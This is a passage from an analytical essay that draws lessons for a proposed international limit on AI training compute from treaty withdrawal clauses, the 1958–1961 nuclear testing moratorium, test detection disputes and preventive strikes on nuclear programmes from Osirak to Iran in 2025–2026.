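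Others wanted to hold a departing state responsible for violations it committed before its exit took effect. *Exiting Custom* (Helfer, 2010) describes this continuing responsibility as part of the general law of treaties. The Non-Proliferation and Disarmament Initiative, a group of non-nuclear states, has likewise argued that the general rules on leaving treaties apply alongside Article X. In 2009, the Security Council endorsed continuing responsibility and encouraged countries that export nuclear equipment to reserve a right to demand it back from a buyer that leaves the treaty.

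None of this became a binding rule about withdrawal. Ford blames China for protecting North Korea from the start. The treaty's review conferences also work by consensus, and many non-aligned states regard withdrawal as a sovereign right that they are reluctant to narrow while the nuclear powers keep their arsenals. A new treaty can include a stricter clause. The 2017 Treaty on the Prohibition of Nuclear Weapons requires twelve months' notice and prevents a party at war from leaving until the war ends, but no state with nuclear weapons has signed it.

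The proposals would also have limited effect. Holding a state responsible after withdrawal for earlier violations would not deter one that complies until the day it leaves, and a state that has just built a bomb is unlikely to return its centrifuges. Requiring returns would be even less effective under an AI agreement, because even if a supplier demanded its chips back, the departing government could keep copies of every model it had trained on them.

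### Iran's threat to withdraw

Members of Iran's parliament began drafting a withdrawal bill in June 2025, after Israel attacked the country's nuclear sites. The threat grew during the war that Israel and the United States began in February 2026. In September, Mohsen Rezaei, who heads Iran's Supreme National Security Council, said the decision would depend on US behaviour, according to Xinhua's *Iran's decision on NPT withdrawal depends on U.S. behavior* (2026). Naharnet's *Clerics say Iran should consider withdrawal from nuclear treaty* (2026) reported that on 12 November the Assembly of Experts, the clerical body that appoints the supreme leader, called a review of membership an "unavoidable necessity". On 23 November the foreign ministry said Iran was still a party and had not decided to leave, according to Sputnik's *伊朗外交部：伊朗目前仍是《不扩散核武器条约》缔约国，尚未决定退出* (2026).

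Iran would probably satisfy Article X more easily than North Korea did. Attacks on nuclear sites relate to the treaty's subject much more directly than a military exercise does, and Iran could give the full three months' notice.

The treaty's three-month notice period may deter states from leaving. Vetogate's *مقترح برلماني إيراني للانسحاب من معاهدة عدم انتشار الأسلحة النووية* (2026) reports a disagreement between two Iranian members of parliament in September. Hosseinali Haji Deligani submitted an urgent withdrawal bill, arguing that after two rounds of attacks, membership brought Iran only harm. Ahmad Bakhshayesh Ardestani replied that Iran would not leave, on instructions from higher officials. He said it should leave only once it had a nuclear weapon, because even discussing withdrawal could harm the country. Giving notice allows enemies three months to strike, so a state that fears attack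 has reason to build the weapon first and announce its exit afterwards. A government that planned to exceed a limit on AI training might reason in the same way.

### Two American exits

The United States has left two arms control treaties under clauses that set the same "extraordinary events" test and require six months' notice. The Anti-Ballistic Missile (ABM) Treaty of 1972 restricted American and Soviet defences against long-range missiles. President George W. Bush gave notice in December 2001, saying that the treaty hindered the country's defence against missile attacks by terrorists or "rogue" states. He did not accuse Russia of cheating. President Putin called the decision a mistake but did not dispute the right to make it, and the treaty ended on schedule in June 2002.

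The exit from the 1987 Intermediate-Range Nuclear Forces (INF) Treaty depended on a disputed fact, the range of a Russian missile. The treaty banned American and Russian ground-launched missiles with ranges between 500 and 5,500 kilometres. From 2014 the United States accused Russia of breaking it, and later identified the missile as the 9M729. American officials said that Russia had flown it well beyond 500 kilometres from a fixed launcher and then shorter distances from a mobile one, to disguise its range. Russia put the maximum range at 480 kilometres and made its own accusations, including that American missile-defence launchers in Romania could fire banned cruise missiles. The two governments had a joint commission for such disputes, but it could not decide anything unless both agreed.

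NATO backed the American finding in December 2018. The United States gave notice of withdrawal from the INF Treaty in February 2019, and the treaty ended on 2 August. The United States never had to prove the missile's range, because the withdrawal clause required only that it decide its supreme interests were in danger. The finding may well have been right, but a sincere mistake would have ended the treaty just as lawfully. The United States tested a ground-launched cruise missile of the banned type sixteen days after the withdrawal took effect, so it had clearly used the notice period to prepare.

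### Four months' notice for an AI limit

Finke (2026), in *International Agreements to Limit Frontier AI*, proposes a similar exit clause for an AI agreement, which would let any member leave early because of extraordinary events, with four months' notice. The agreement, between China and the NATO countries, would cap the computing power used to train a model, as does a draft treaty from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute. It would last five years, while a new organisation worked out the conditions for relaxing the cap. Members could then accept those conditions, extend the agreement by two years or let it end.

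Finke supports the exit clause only reluctantly. He wants a condition for loosening the limits to track the real level of risk, preserve sovereignty, be verifiable and have good precedents, in that order of importance. He rates an extraordinary-events clause low on risk and verifiability, high on sovereignty and medium on precedent. He keeps it mainly because he assumes that some country outside the agreement has a realistic chance of developing frontier AI. Otherwise he would drop it, citing the controversies over the ABM Treaty and the NPT, and the relative success of the Washington Naval Treaty of 1922, which limited warships. The naval example is weak because that treaty also let members leave, without giving a reason, after a fixed term and two years' notice. Japan gave notice in 1934, and the treaty ended for everyone two years later.

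The four-month notice period comes from a scenario in which an outside country that was far behind buys enough chips for a training run at the cap and starts to build a data centre for them. Members should be able to leave in time to stay ahead. Finke uses data from the research group Epoch AI, which show that the fastest planned gigawatt-scale data centre will take 12 months to build and the fastest completed frontier data centre took around four, and he chooses the shorter figure. If the outsider needs *b* months to build, and a member takes *d* months to notice and decide before serving *n* months' notice, the member is free by the time the data centre is built only if *d* + *n* is no greater than *b*. If building and notice both take four months, the member would have to serve notice on the day construction starts, whereas a 12-month build would give it eight months to investigate first.

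Four months is a short notice period for a treaty, though a month longer than the NPT's. Finke places it at the 28th percentile of the 86 agreements studied in *Exit, No Exit* (Koremenos and Nau, 2010), so nearly three quarters of them require more. The usual argument for a long period is that it discourages sudden, opportunistic exits, as *How withdrawal provisions affect multilateral environmental agreement* (2020) explains, citing Koremenos and Nau. Finke's calculation omits this effect. It addresses how quickly a member must be able to respond to an outsider, not how much time the remaining members need to respond to a member that leaves.

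Even a four-month notice period may be too long if AI progress speeds up. Suppose a member has a seven-month lead, the gap Finke assumes between the United States and China, and stands still during the notice period while an outsider advances at *r* times the old pace. The outsider then makes progress that would have taken 4*r* months at the old pace. If *r* is 1, the member still leads by three months. If *r* is 2, METR's central estimate for recent progress at Anthropic, the outsider gains eight months and overtakes it. The outsider draws level if *r* is 1.75. This overstates the danger somewhat, because a cap on computing power would not stop members from improving their algorithms, and outsiders would probably start further back and progress more slowly than Anthropic. But Finke notes that construction could become faster, and an outsider that already had a large data centre for running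 models could switch it to training without building anything.

If AI progress is slow and data centres take a year to build, members could accept a notice period of six months or more, which would leave more time for diplomacy. A longer period need not disadvantage the remaining members, since each could give its own notice on the day it heard of the first and be free of the agreement at almost the same time. However, if members respond this way, one exit could quickly end the agreement.

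Drafters could instead set two notice periods, perhaps three months for a member that faces a new outside competitor and a year for any other reason. Every member would then be tempted to claim the shorter one, so others would need a way to check the claim. Checking for a new competitor is much easier than checking a claim about supreme interests, because a large data centre under construction is visible from satellites.

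## The nuclear testing moratorium of 1958–1961

The first halt in nuclear testing began in 1958, when the United States, Britain and the Soviet Union, then the only countries that had tested nuclear weapons, stopped on the basis of separate public statements. No treaty created the halt, so it had no withdrawal clause. Each government set its own conditions and judged for itself whether the others had met them. The halt lasted almost three years and then collapsed within days.

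### Three separate promises

According to *The Making of the Limited Test Ban Treaty, 1958-1963* (Burr and Montford, 2003), the United States, the Soviet Union and Britain exploded 231 nuclear devices in the atmosphere between 1953 and 1958. Public fear of radioactive fallout grew. At the end of March 1958 the Soviet Union, which had just finished a large series of tests, said it would stop testing on the condition that the United States cancel a series it had already announced. In his *Letter to Nikita Khrushchev, Chairman, Council of Ministers, U.S.S.R* (1958), President Dwight Eisenhower complained that the promise came "in bold headlines" and its condition "in small type". The United States went ahead with its tests, and the Soviet Union resumed testing in September.

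That summer, scientists from eight countries met in Geneva to study whether violations of a test ban could be detected. They concluded that 170 monitoring posts could detect atmospheric explosions down to one kiloton, the energy of 1,000 tons of TNT, and 90% of underground explosions down to five kilotons. The next day, 22 August, Eisenhower offered in his *Statement by the President Following the Geneva Meeting of Experts* (1958) to halt US testing for one year from the start of negotiations, unless the Soviet Union resumed testing. The United States would then be willing to renew the halt each year, subject to a determination that an agreed inspection system was working and that wider arms control was making satisfactory progress. He did not say who would make that determination.

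The talks were to open on 31 October, and all three countries hurried to test before then. The United States alone fired 37 shots in Nevada in about seven weeks.

The Soviet Union tested twice more, on 1 and 3 November, so the condition in Eisenhower's offer failed almost at once. In his *Statement by the President Concerning the Continued Testing of Nuclear Weapons* (1958), he declared on 7 November that the Soviet tests relieved the United States "from any obligation under its offer". He added that it would still refrain from testing "for the time being", but would reconsider if the Soviet Union did not soon stop. The United States did not test again for 34 months. The Soviet Union may only have been finishing its series, in which case an immediate American test would have ended the moratorium over two explosions that made little difference. Eisenhower avoided this by deciding separately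 whether the other side had tested and how to respond.

The promises became looser in 1959. In August the United States extended its halt to the end of the year, and the Soviet Union pledged not to resume testing unless the Western powers did. New York's governor, Nelson Rockefeller, argued that the country should start testing again, perhaps underground, as Time reported. On 29 December, Eisenhower said in his *Statement by the President on the Expiration of the Voluntary Moratorium* (1959) that the United States would consider itself free to resume from January 1960, and he promised only to announce any resumption first. Both countries nevertheless refrained from testing for another 20 months. The official American and Soviet lists of tests, released in the 1990s, contain no explosions between 3 November 1958 and 1 September 1961.

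### Telling an explosion from an earthquake

Negotiators in Geneva were meanwhile trying to replace these statements with a treaty, and they disagreed mainly about underground tests. An atmospheric explosion releases radioactive debris that aircraft can collect far away, but an underground explosion may produce only a seismic signal, and many earthquakes produce signals of similar strength. Seismologists can sometimes tell the two apart by the ground's first movement. An explosion pushes outward in all directions, so every station should record a push first, whereas an earthquake pushes towards some stations and pulls away from others. The method fails when the first movement is too faint to detect above background noise.

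The 1958 experts had relied heavily on one American underground test, the 1.7-kiloton Rainier shot of 1957. The Hardtack II series, held in Nevada in October 1958, included several more underground tests, the largest about 20 kilotons, and these produced weaker signals than scientists had expected from Rainier. In January 1959 the United States announced that underground tests were harder to identify than the experts had thought. American scientists raised their estimate of the yield at which the Geneva network would work well from five kilotons to about 20. Burr and Montford note that this pessimism proved mistaken, but it encouraged opponents of a ban. Soviet delegates suspected a pretext and refused for months to discuss the new data. When a joint technical group failed to agree in December 1959, Eisenhower blamed "politically guided Soviet experts".

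Albert Latter, a physicist at the RAND Corporation, raised a second problem in 1959 when he calculated that a large underground cavity could muffle a blast. In a big enough cavity, the pressure on the walls stays low enough for the rock to spring back instead of crushing, so much less energy goes into seismic waves. Latter thought this "decoupling" might weaken the signal by a factor of about 300. If a network can detect explosions above a yield *T*, and a cavity weakens the signal by a factor *D*, a state can hide any test with a yield up to *T* × *D*. With *T* at five kilotons and *D* at 300, the limit is 1.5 megatons, which is more than the yield of most weapons in today's arsenals.

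This calculation ignores the size of the chamber that would have to be dug. *An example of regional seismicity recovery on June 22, 2020* (Kitov, 2026) gives a cavity radius of roughly 20 metres for one kiloton. Volume grows in proportion to yield, so 1.5 megatons would need a chamber about 230 metres in radius. Decoupling has also worked less well in practice than in Latter's theory. *U.S. Accuses China of Nuclear Test, Preparations* (Liang, 2026) cites a 2012 study by the American National Academies, which found that the highest decoupling factor on record was 70, in salt, and expected only 20 to 40 in rock.

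The other way to settle a doubtful case was to send inspectors. In the early 1960s American officials usually discussed 20 visits a year, enough to sample a fifth of the unidentified seismic events on Soviet territory. Soviet officials, when they accepted inspections at all, usually offered three. Suppose there were 100 such events, inspectors picked among them at random, and they always recognised a test. With 20 visits, they would have a 20% chance of catching a single secret test and a 90% chance of catching at least one of ten. With three visits, the chances would be 3% and 27%. Inspectors would choose the most suspicious events, so three visits would be more effective than these figures suggest.

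Khrushchev wrote in his memoirs that the Soviet Union resisted inspections because inspectors "would have discovered that we were in a relatively weak position". The United States could easily read that resistance as a sign of cheating.

### What counted as a test

The United States also had a doubtful case, which it decided in secret. In June 1959, Los Alamos scientists reported that several weapons in the stockpile or about to enter it might not be "one-point safe", meaning that an accident that set off the conventional explosive at a single point could cause a nuclear explosion. Redesigning the weapons seemed to require nuclear tests, which the moratorium ruled out.

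Los Alamos proposed a substitute, described in *Hydronuclear Experiments* (Thorn and Westervelt, 1987). Scientists would set off a weapon's conventional explosive around far less uranium or plutonium than a bomb needs, then repeat this with slightly more each time until they could measure the start of a chain reaction. Nobody had discussed such experiments when the moratorium began. The chairman of the Atomic Energy Commission told Eisenhower that no experiment would release more nuclear energy than a pound of high explosive. Los Alamos received Eisenhower's approval in a message dated 31 December 1959, which described this type of experiment as "not a nuclear weapon test".

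Two days earlier Eisenhower had told the public that "laboratory-type experimentation" would continue. Few people could have guessed that this included chain reactions in modified weapons buried 50 to 100 feet underground. Los Alamos conducted 35 of the experiments, beginning on 12 January 1960, and the Livermore laboratory conducted fewer in Nevada. The largest energy release at Los Alamos was equivalent to four-tenths of a pound of explosive. Officials had an announcement ready in case they needed one, but the programme went virtually unnoticed until Eisenhower's science adviser mentioned it in a 1976 memoir.

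The American reading was reasonable. Thorn and Westervelt, who both worked at Los Alamos, write that the experiments exposed real dangers and could contribute almost nothing to the design of new boosted weapons, the main type then in development. But the programme also kept some testing skills alive, and because there was no agreed definition of a test, a Soviet official who learned of the programme could have argued that a chain reaction in a weapon assembly was a test, however small.

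American officials later set two other limits on permitted experiments. During test-ban talks in the late 1970s, the Carter administration decided that a treaty should allow experiments with yields of up to 100 pounds of TNT. Since the 1990s the United States has held to a "zero-yield" standard, which forbids any self-sustaining (supercritical) chain reaction. Some of the 1960–61 experiments were slightly supercritical and would have violated it. A government that had promised to stop "frontier training" of AI would face similar choices, such as whether a short run to test a safety method counts, and could make them just as privately.

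### The return to testing

France, which had not promised to stop testing, exploded a device of about 70 kilotons in the Algerian Sahara on 13 February 1960 and carried out three more tests by April 1961. Since France belonged to NATO, the Soviet Union could argue that a Western power had tested and that the Soviet pledge had lapsed. The United States could answer that the pledge concerned Western powers resuming tests, and that a country which had never tested could not resume. Both readings were defensible, and no tribunal had authority to choose between them.

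At the end of August 1961 the Soviet Union announced that it would resume testing, and it did so on 1 September. By early November it had set off nearly 60 explosions. The largest, on 30 October, yielded about 50 megatons, more than three times the yield of the biggest American test.

President John F. Kennedy and the British prime minister, Harold Macmillan, proposed on 3 September that all three countries immediately stop atmospheric tests, without inspections. Khrushchev refused. The United States began testing underground on 15 September but waited until April 1962 to test in the atmosphere. Its largest atmospheric explosion that year yielded just over eight megatons. The two sides together tested more than 200 weapons in 1961 and 1962.

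French testing is the weakest explanation for the Soviet decision. Khrushchev continued the moratorium for 18 months after the first French explosion, and the French programme was small. French testing may have given him little more than a public justification.

The Berlin crisis fits the timing better. In June 1961 Khrushchev renewed his threat to the Western position in the city. On 10 July he told Soviet weapons scientists that tests would resume that autumn, according to the memoirs of the physicist Andrei Sakharov, who was there and objected. Kennedy announced a military build-up over Berlin two weeks later. The crisis may well have persuaded Khrushchev that he needed a show of strength, but he told the scientists of the decision before Kennedy's announcement, which counts against the Soviet claim that Western preparations for war had forced it.

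Soviet commanders, like the Pentagon, had long wanted to test. Their demands made restraint hard for both governments, but the demands were present throughout the moratorium, so they cannot by themselves explain why it broke in 1961. The most likely cause seems to be military demand combined with the Berlin crisis.

The scale of the series shows that the Soviet Union had spent months preparing for it during the moratorium. In March 1962 Kennedy said that the United States would never again offer a moratorium without inspections, but this episode only partly supports that conclusion. The inspections under discussion were meant to find secret explosions, whereas the Soviet Union had announced its return to testing and had never promised not to prepare for it. The United States was less ready. By 1959 many of Los Alamos's testing experts had moved to other work, and Thorn and Westervelt credit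 the hydronuclear programme with restoring some of the skills that the laboratory needed in September 1961.

### The treaty of 1963

In August 1963 the three governments signed the Partial Test Ban Treaty, which banned tests in the atmosphere, in space and under water but allowed them underground. The moratorium arguably helped, because it gave the negotiators almost three years to find out which tests each side could detect. In February 1960 Eisenhower proposed ending tests "in all the environments that can now be effectively controlled" (*The President's News Conference*, 1960). By that spring the three governments had nearly agreed on a treaty that would ban everything except small underground tests, with a further moratorium on those. They still had to settle the number of inspections and the length of that moratorium when the Soviet Union shot down an American U-2 spy plane on 1 May,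 and they lost the chance to conclude the treaty.

The treaty's basic bargain was older than the moratorium. A 1958 memorandum in the U.S. State Department's published records describes a message from Willard Libby, an atomic energy commissioner, and the physicist Edward Teller. They suggested banning fallout beyond the test sites while letting everyone test underground, so that public opinion would not force a complete stop. Khrushchev rejected a limited ban until the late spring of 1963. By then the Cuban missile crisis had frightened both governments, and both had completed large test series. The moratorium probably made the treaty easier to draft, but the crisis and the completed test series did more to make the governments want it.

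Each government could detect atmospheric tests with its own instruments, so the treaty also did not require inspectors, the issue that the Geneva talks could not settle. The American military chiefs supported the treaty on condition that the United States continued underground testing and improved its monitoring.

### The accusations of 2025 and 2026

The present halt in testing also depends partly on unilateral promises. The Comprehensive Nuclear-Test-Ban Treaty (CTBT) of 1996 bans all nuclear explosions, but it cannot take effect until nine more countries ratify it, including the United States and China. The United States has observed a voluntary moratorium since 1992. On 30 October 2025 President Trump said the country would test "on an equal basis" with others, and a few days later he said in a television interview that Russia and China were testing secretly.

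On 6 February 2026, Thomas DiNanno, the senior State Department official for arms control, detailed the charge at the Conference on Disarmament (2026) in Geneva, saying that China had carried out a nuclear test on 22 June 2020 and had used decoupling to hide it. China denied this and called the accusation a pretext for American testing. DiNanno suggested that the Chinese tests had motivated Trump's order, according to a CNN report carried by KRDO. But TWZ's *China Secretly Testing Nuclear Weapons And Covering Its Tracks, U.S. Alleges* points out that the State Department had not mentioned such tests in its April 2025 compliance report. Officials may have kept the evidence secret, or they may have reread old data once they wanted a reason to test.

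According to the CTBTO (2026), which runs the CTBT's monitoring network, a station picked up two very small seismic events 12 seconds apart at 9:18 GMT that day. Their estimated locations are roughly 60 kilometres apart. The network can identify explosions of about 500 tons of TNT or more, and these events were far below that, so the organisation could not say with confidence what caused them. NORSAR, a Norwegian seismological foundation, found a small signal from the region of Lop Nur, China's old test site. The pattern could fit an explosion, but an earthquake can look similar when only one good station records it. NORSAR could neither confirm nor refute the charge, and CSIS's *Satellite Imagery Analysis of China's Alleged 2020 Nuclear Test at Lop Nur* was also inconclusive.

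Kitov reprocessed the network's data for 21 to 23 June with a more sensitive method that searches for signals resembling those of past events. It found 30 events in the wider region, where routine processing had listed only one. Their timing suggests most came from mining and other industry. An analyst still needs to check the results, but they show how many non-nuclear signals appear once a monitor looks for smaller events.

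In September 2026 American officials put the Chinese explosion at ten tons, according to the Arms Control Association's *Nuclear-Weapon States Consult as Trump Talks Denuclearization* (2026). If that figure describes the strength of the signal, and a cavity in rock weakened the signal by a factor of 20 to 40, the true yield would have been 200 to 400 tons. A test of that size would be useful for designing weapons, while an unmuffled ten-ton test would be much less useful, mainly for safety work and simple designs. The seismic record alone cannot show which it was, or whether there was a nuclear explosion at all.

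According to the Arms Control Association's *U.S. Makes Noncompliance Charges*, the US State Department has accused Russia of breaking the zero-yield standard with even smaller experiments, while admitting that it did not know how many supercritical tests, "if any", had taken place. Remote sensors would probably have missed the Los Alamos experiments of 1960 too.

American officials have nevertheless treated their findings as grounds for changing policy. According to The Washington Times (2026), Christopher Yeaw, an assistant secretary of state, said that a country that keeps to zero yield while its rivals test is at an "intolerable disadvantage". Eisenhower had firmer evidence in November 1958, when the Soviet Union tested so openly that his government announced it within days, but he chose to wait.

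The CTBT provides for on-site inspections that could help settle such disputes, but only once the treaty is in force. Neither the United States nor China has ratified it, which has helped keep it from entering into force. In the meantime, the United States is trying to improve its own detection. On 30 September 2026 it set off chemical explosives in a Nevada tunnel to study muffled blasts, according to The Straits Times' *US says it conducted experiment aimed at improving ability to detect* (2026). CNN reported in October that the two governments had discussed visits to each other's test sites and that China had proposed visits to weapons laboratories. Senior Chinese officials told the Arms Control Association that they had made no such proposal.

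## Attacks on nuclear programmes

A government that suspects a rival of building nuclear weapons can also try to destroy the rival's programme. Israel bombed a reactor in Iraq in 1981 and another in Syria in 2007. In June 2025 it attacked Iran's nuclear sites, and the United States joined in nine days later. In each case the attacker acted on its own estimate of what the other government intended and how soon it could have a bomb.

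### Self-defence before an attack

Article 2(4) of the UN Charter bans the threat or use of force against other states. A state may still use force if the Security Council authorises it, or in self-defence under Article 51 "if an armed attack occurs". Each state decides for itself whether it may act in self-defence, though it must report its action to the Council. The Council can condemn the action afterwards unless a permanent member vetoes the resolution.

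Lawyers disagree about how early the right to self-defence begins. According to Middle East Eye, the international lawyer Marko Milanovic distinguishes three positions. The strictest allows a state to use force only once an attack has occurred. The second also allows pre-emption (force against an imminent attack). The most permissive also allows prevention (force against a danger expected later).

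The usual test for pre-emption comes from the dispute over the *Caroline*, an American steamer that British forces burned in 1837 because it was supplying rebels in Canada. The American secretary of state, Daniel Webster, wrote that Britain had to show a need for self-defence that was "instant, overwhelming, leaving no choice of means, and no moment for deliberation". Most governments and lawyers now accept some right to act before an imminent attack. The ICJ left the question open in its 1986 judgment on Nicaragua because the parties had not raised it.

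The main dispute is over what "imminent" means when the feared weapon is nuclear. Nicholas Tsagourias, a law professor, defends a broad reading in Articles of War's *Assessing the Legality of Israel’s Action Against Iran Under International Law* (2025). He would consider the gravity of the feared attack, the rival's capabilities and past attacks, and whether the state has reached its "last window of opportunity" to prevent the attack. He argues that a right of self-defence would mean little to a country that had to wait until it had suffered a nuclear strike. Britain, Australia and the United States have adopted similar views of imminence.

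Terry Gill, a professor of military law, replies in Articles of War's *Israel (and the United States) vs. Iran* (2025) that this would make self-defence almost the same as preventive war. He would still require persuasive evidence that the rival can launch a serious attack in the foreseeable future, that it has taken concrete steps towards one, and that other ways of stopping the attack would fail.

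Tsagourias's argument is strong if a hostile government is about to acquire a bomb and means to use it. But a window of opportunity can also close for reasons unrelated to any planned attack, such as the rival being about to repair its air defences. If a closing window were enough to justify force, a state could lawfully attack almost any enemy that was temporarily weak. In 2004, a UN panel proposed that a government with good evidence of a more distant danger should take it to the Security Council. If the Council refuses to act, the panel argued, there is by definition still time for other methods. This assumes that the rival does not use the time to move its programme underground.

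### Osirak

In 1975 France agreed to sell Iraq a 70-megawatt research reactor, later known as Osirak. Iraq had joined the NPT, but Saddam Hussein, then vice-president, publicly described the purchase as the first actual step towards an Arab atomic weapon. *Preventive Attacks Against Nuclear Programs and the “Success” at Osiraq* (Reiter, 2005) reports that he ordered his scientists to build an atomic weapon in December 1979. Eight Israeli aircraft destroyed the reactor on 7 June 1981, before it had started operating. The raid killed ten Iraqi soldiers and a French civilian, according to Fuhrmann's *Preventive War and the Spread of Nuclear Programs*.

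Israel was therefore right about Saddam's intentions, but its estimate of what the reactor could do was much less well supported. Reiter collected several estimates of how much plutonium the reactor could have produced in a year. The last column below shows how long it would take at each rate to make 5 kilograms, enough for one bomb of a very advanced design that Iraq might not have mastered.

| Who made the estimate | Plutonium per year | Time to make 5 kg |
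|---|---|---|
| Israel | 8 kg | 7.5 months |
| France | 4 kg | 15 months |
| Iraq | 2 kg | 2.5 years |
| CIA | 1 kg | 5 years |

The US Congressional Research Service was even more cautious, estimating that one bomb would most likely take 10 to 30 years. Menachem Begin, Israel's prime minister, said that if Israel had stood by, Saddam would have produced "three, four, five bombs". Producing three to five bombs would have taken two to three years even at the Israeli rate, and 15 to 25 years at the CIA's rate.

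Iraq would also have had to hide the work. French technicians were always at the site, and IAEA inspectors would have visited at least monthly. Making enough plutonium for one bomb would have taken about 1,200 movements of highly radioactive rods in and out of the reactor pool. It would also have used more fuel than normal research, and France could have stopped supplying fuel. Roger Richter, a former IAEA official, doubted that inspections would work, and Iraq had kept inspectors out for several months in 1980 after an Iranian air raid. Reiter answers that some French technicians stayed and that the IAEA later accounted for all the fuel. His case seems convincing against slow, secret production but is weaker against a government that openly expels the inspectors, as North Korea later did, although Iraq would then have had only the fuel it already held.

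On 19 June the Security Council, including the United States, unanimously condemned the raid in resolution 487 as a clear violation of the Charter. The resolution recognised Iraq's right to redress and called on Israel to put its own nuclear facilities under IAEA safeguards, but it imposed no sanctions. According to Just Security's *An Unserious Justification for an Unnecessary War*, American officials said at the time that a state's military capacity to destroy another was not enough to justify force, and that they had seen no evidence of a planned Iraqi attack.

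Supporters of the raid point out that Iraq had no nuclear weapon when it invaded Kuwait in 1990. Braut-Hegghammer (2011), in *Revisiting Osirak*, used new Iraqi sources to reach a more mixed judgment. She concluded that the raid forced Iraq onto a harder and slower technical route but also triggered a covert weapons programme. A decade later, despite gross inefficiency, that programme had brought Iraq to the threshold of being able to make nuclear weapons. Media Matters' *WSJ Distorts Osirak Strike Outcome To Justify Pre-Emptive Strike* (2011) quotes an earlier article in which she dated the covert programme to September 1981, three months after the raid. Before that, she wrote, Iraq had no organisation, staff or funding dedicated to acquiring nuclear weapons.

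The best-known figures for the expansion come from Khidhir Hamza, a physicist who worked on the programme and later left Iraq. In remarks partly quoted in the online encyclopaedia article *Operation Opera*, he said the programme grew from 400 people and $400 million before the raid to 7,000 people and $10 billion afterwards. These are one man's recollections, and Reiter shows that Hamza gave differing accounts of whether Iraq could have evaded inspections. His figures are probably better evidence that the programme grew than of how much it grew.

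The raid may not have caused all of this growth. Saddam had already ordered a bomb in 1979, and his war with Iran gave him another reason to want one. But the covert programme was harder to watch than Osirak because it had no French technicians, and it ended only with the 1991 war and the inspections that followed. *Israel's Attack on Osiraq*, a 2004 thesis more favourable to the raid, concluded that the raid had bought time but that this benefit could not be repeated, because later targets would be dispersed and better protected.

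### Syria and Stuxnet

In 2007 Israel discovered that Syria was building a reactor at al-Kibar with North Korean help, and Prime Minister Ehud Olmert asked President George W. Bush to bomb it. Bush wrote in his memoirs that American intelligence agencies were confident that the building held a reactor but had little confidence that Syria had a weapons programme. He refused because he expected "severe blowback" if the United States bombed a sovereign country without warning or an announced justification. Olmert had much the same evidence about the building and ordered an Israeli attack that September.

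Few governments condemned Israel's raid on Syria. Israel did not publicly admit it until 2018, and Syria denied that the building was a reactor and bulldozed the remains. Gill disagrees with observers who took the muted response for approval, because silence is not evidence that states accept a new legal right, and Israel offered no legal justification for them to accept. Syria also had its own reason to stay quiet, since a protest would have drawn attention to a reactor it had not declared to the IAEA.

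A state can sabotage a nuclear programme without publicly accusing the country that runs it. In 2010 security researchers discovered Stuxnet, malware that had damaged centrifuges at Iran's Natanz enrichment plant while showing the operators normal readings. Outside analysts estimated that it destroyed about 1,000 of roughly 9,000 centrifuges. Journalists traced it to the United States and Israel, though neither government has officially admitted responsibility. Iran replaced the centrifuges within months, and its stock of enriched uranium continued to grow.

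The Tallinn Manual, a 2013 study of how international law applies to cyber operations, records that some of its experts thought the damage was serious enough to count as an armed attack. But no government claimed responsibility for the operation, so none had to explain why it was necessary or show its evidence, and other states had no justification to assess.

### Iran in June 2025

By 2025 Iran had a large stock of uranium enriched to 60%, a short technical step from the 90% used in weapons. The IAEA put the stock at 440.9 kilograms on 13 June 2025, according to EconoTimes' *IAEA Chief Presses Iran for Access as Uranium Stockpile Remains Unverified* (2026). Rafael Grossi, the head of the IAEA, said this could be enough for ten bombs, according to AP's *Iran tells UN nuclear agency that monitoring cannot proceed* (2026). He had said in April that Iran did not have a weapon but could have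 one in "a matter of months, not years".

On 31 May the IAEA reported that Iran had used undeclared nuclear material at several undeclared sites in the past, but that it had no credible indications that an undeclared, structured weapons programme was still under way. On 12 June the IAEA's board declared Iran in breach of its obligations.

The American and Israeli governments drew different conclusions about Iran's intentions. In March Tulsi Gabbard, the US director of national intelligence, testified that Iran was not building a nuclear weapon and that its supreme leader had not reauthorised the programme he suspended in 2003. Israel said Iranian scientists had secretly done experiments needed for a bomb. According to Just Security's *A New War or a New Stage in an Ongoing War*, Israeli intelligence reportedly believed that Iran was preparing to test the assembly of a weapon under cover of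 its talks with the United States. President Trump said he did not care what Gabbard had said and that he thought Iran was very close to having a weapon.

Both governments could agree about the uranium and still disagree about whether Iran had decided to build a bomb. The IAEA could measure the stockpile, but a decision by a few leaders leaves much less evidence. Gabbard later said that Iran could make a weapon within weeks to months if it chose to finish one.

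Israel attacked Iran on 13 June with about 200 aircraft, two days before American and Iranian negotiators were due to meet again. Its targets included nuclear sites, scientists and military commanders. On 22 June American aircraft dropped very large bombs on underground facilities at Fordow and Natanz, and a submarine fired missiles at Isfahan.

ICIR's *Are Israel's actions in Iran illegal* reported that the Israeli armed forces called the operation "preemptive", while Israel's ambassador to the UN called it a "preventative strike". Tsagourias considered the attack lawful even on the ordinary meaning of imminence. Gill disagreed, partly because negotiations were still going on. In Just Security, the Israeli scholars Amichai Cohen and Yuval Shany agreed with the critics that preventive self-defence is unlawful, but they defended the operation as an escalation of an existing conflict. They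 argued that Israel and Iran had been at war since at least October 2023, through Iran's allies and through direct missile strikes. They also noted that the timing was partly due to the weakness of Iran's air defences after earlier Israeli strikes.

Estimates of the damage differed almost as widely as those of the threat. Trump said the strikes had "obliterated" the sites. A leaked preliminary assessment by the Pentagon's own intelligence agency put the delay at a few months. The director of the CIA said Iran would need years to rebuild several key facilities, and in July the Pentagon settled on an estimate of one to two years. Grossi thought Iran could be enriching some uranium again within months. These estimates partly measured different things, since rebuilding a large plant takes much longer than restarting a few surviving centrifuges. They also barely account for the uranium already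 enriched to 60%, which Iran may have moved.

### Another war and fewer inspections

The United States and Israel attacked Iran again on 28 February 2026. In its *Letter dated 10 March 2026* to the Security Council, the United States argued that any analysis of imminence must account for Iran's "decades of consistently malign foreign and domestic conduct", going back to the seizure of the American embassy in 1979. It also described the war as the latest stage of an ongoing conflict and said it was defending Israel.

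The 2025 strikes had made this harder to argue. D'Alessandra (2026), in *Operation Epic Fury and the International Law on the Use of Force*, found no evidence of an imminent Iranian attack and noted that active hostilities had stopped after the 2025 ceasefire. Cohen and Shany, whom she quotes, also thought the 2026 case was weaker because the earlier strikes had set back the nuclear programme. In March the director of the US National Counterterrorism Center resigned, writing that Iran had posed no imminent threat. A hostile record helps in judging what a government might do next. But if the record alone can make a threat imminent, the threat stays imminent for as long as the hostility lasts, and the imminence requirement no longer limits when a state may attack.

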